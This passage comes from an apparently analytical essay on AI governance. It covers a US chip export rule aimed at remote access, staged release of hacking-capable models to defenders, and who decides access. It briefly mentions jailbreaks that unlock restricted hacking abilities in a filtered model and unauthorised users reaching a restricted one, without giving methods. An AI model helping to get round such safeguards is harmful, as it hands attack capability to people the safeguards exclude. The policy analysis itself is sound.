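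In a milder case, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6, the first such request that an American AI company had received before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview began with 20 partners, and Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reports. OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement the long-term default.

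### The chip rule of November 2026

A country that loses access to a foreign model can use an open one or train its own if it has enough chips. American export controls have restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

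The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November targets this route. A supplier needs an American licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies and to companies from 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. TechCrunch calculated that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

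At the chip speed assumed earlier for checking a treaty, 750 such chips would need about 39 days for a training run of 10^24 operations and more than ten years for one of 10^26. The limit allows ordinary business use and modest models but not frontier training. Data centres that share work count as one, so a company cannot get around the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten linked buildings, though ten unlinked buildings would be harder to police.

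The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. Data centres that serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre doesn't supply enough information, that is a warning sign the exporter has to resolve, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips in general, because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if they file reports. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt in every country.

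The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and said that Beijing would take necessary measures to protect its interests, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. The rule also creates problems for countries outside the dispute. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom fell by nearly 20% in a day, and Singapore asked Washington how its legitimate businesses could keep their access.

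The rule is better designed than the June letter. It has a published threshold, exemptions and a public comment period, and it requires licences for physical chips, which the department has controlled for years. Whether it is wise depends on what the United States wants from China. It probably slows Chinese AI training, but it also gives China another reason to build its own chips.

### Does staged access give defenders enough time?

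The argument for staged access is that dangerous abilities eventually spread, so defenders should have them first and repair their systems before attackers catch up. The approach fails if the defenders are slow, the developer gives access to the wrong defenders, the ability leaks, or a rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

Large companies can repair their own code quickly. In three weeks, customers of a public Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws. Volunteers who maintain open-source software are much slower. By 22 May they had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to send fewer reports. That early count missed some unannounced fixes. But if maintainers fixed 75 flaws every two months, fixing the estimated 3,900 serious flaws would take them more than eight years, and even at ten times that pace it would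 take ten months. Users would then have to install the fixes. Extending restricted access will not help much unless someone also pays people to do the repairs.

Anthropic's selection test makes sense for the first 50 or 200 places in Glasswing, because repairing widely used software protects everyone who uses it. The test does less for a hospital with an unusual old system that no vendor is scanning. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, developers and researchers to need the most advanced tools, and 200 is at most 0.2% of that number. Trump's June order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, which is the right priority if it comes with money and staff.

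Each organisation added to a restricted-access programme gives outsiders another possible way to reach the model. If every organisation has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200. The aggregator Feedbagel carried a headline about unauthorised users reaching Claude Mythos, but it gives too little detail to judge how serious this was. A leaked account is much less serious than leaked weights because the developer can close the account. Jailbreaks can also unlock restricted abilities in Fable, the filtered public version. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no technique that broadly unlocked Fable's hacking abilities, but it expected that someone would eventually find one.

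In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. OpenAI developed such models within that time and also restricted access to them. The next company has no obligation to do the same. The lag of four to seven months measured for open models suggests that the advantage Anthropic gave its partners in April was already running out by the autumn.

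Staged access has therefore given browser makers, cloud companies and other well-staffed defenders useful time to fix problems, but it has mostly left volunteers and small institutions with a longer list of known problems.

### Who decides who gets protection

Critics object that a few companies and one government now decide whose systems get repaired first. The companies have a commercial interest in the choice. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, and a company that both sells protection and controls who may buy it has unusual power over its customers. The government has even more power. In June, one official's letter cut off an American company's foreign users, and a later letter restored access only for those on a list he could alter. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through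 private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

While access is scarce, somebody has to choose who gets it, and published criteria would be a first step toward constraining that choice. Anthropic's test of how many people an attack could affect is reasonably clear, whereas OpenAI's list of factors would justify almost any decision. Governments also need criteria for cutting off access. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on added ability. A company should not set the standard for its own punishment, but officials could adopt similar criteria.

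Criteria for access are of limited use if applicants cannot appeal a refusal. OpenAI's guide to Daybreak explains how to apply and how to solve technical problems but describes no way to contest a refusal. A small independent panel could review refusals within, say, two weeks, and could see reasons that a developer would not want to publish. Appeals against a government order need a court or tribunal, since neither a company nor its customers can overrule a minister.

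A government could help people whom the companies turn away by buying chips and lending time on them to universities, hospitals and open-source maintainers. Developers could still refuse them access to closed models, so they would have to use open models, which are some months behind. Those are good enough for dealing with many ordinary security flaws but would do little against an attacker with the newest model.

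The most ambitious approach to other countries is to share benefits with those that accept limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does this by promising help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. A similar agreement for AI could offer chips and early access to defensive models to governments that allow inspections and stop their companies from passing on the chips or models. The chip rule instead relies mainly on pressure, as the US government may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

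Under such a bargain, the supplier could easily withdraw model access. This appeals to the supplier, who can stop serving a state that breaks its promises, but makes the offer less attractive to the state, which saw in June how quickly a foreign government could end access. Chips on a country's own soil are more dependable, but they keep working after the country has broken its promises. A workable bargain would probably combine model access and chips with a guaranteed notice period, and would let the supplier cut off access immediately only if several governments agreed there was an emergency.
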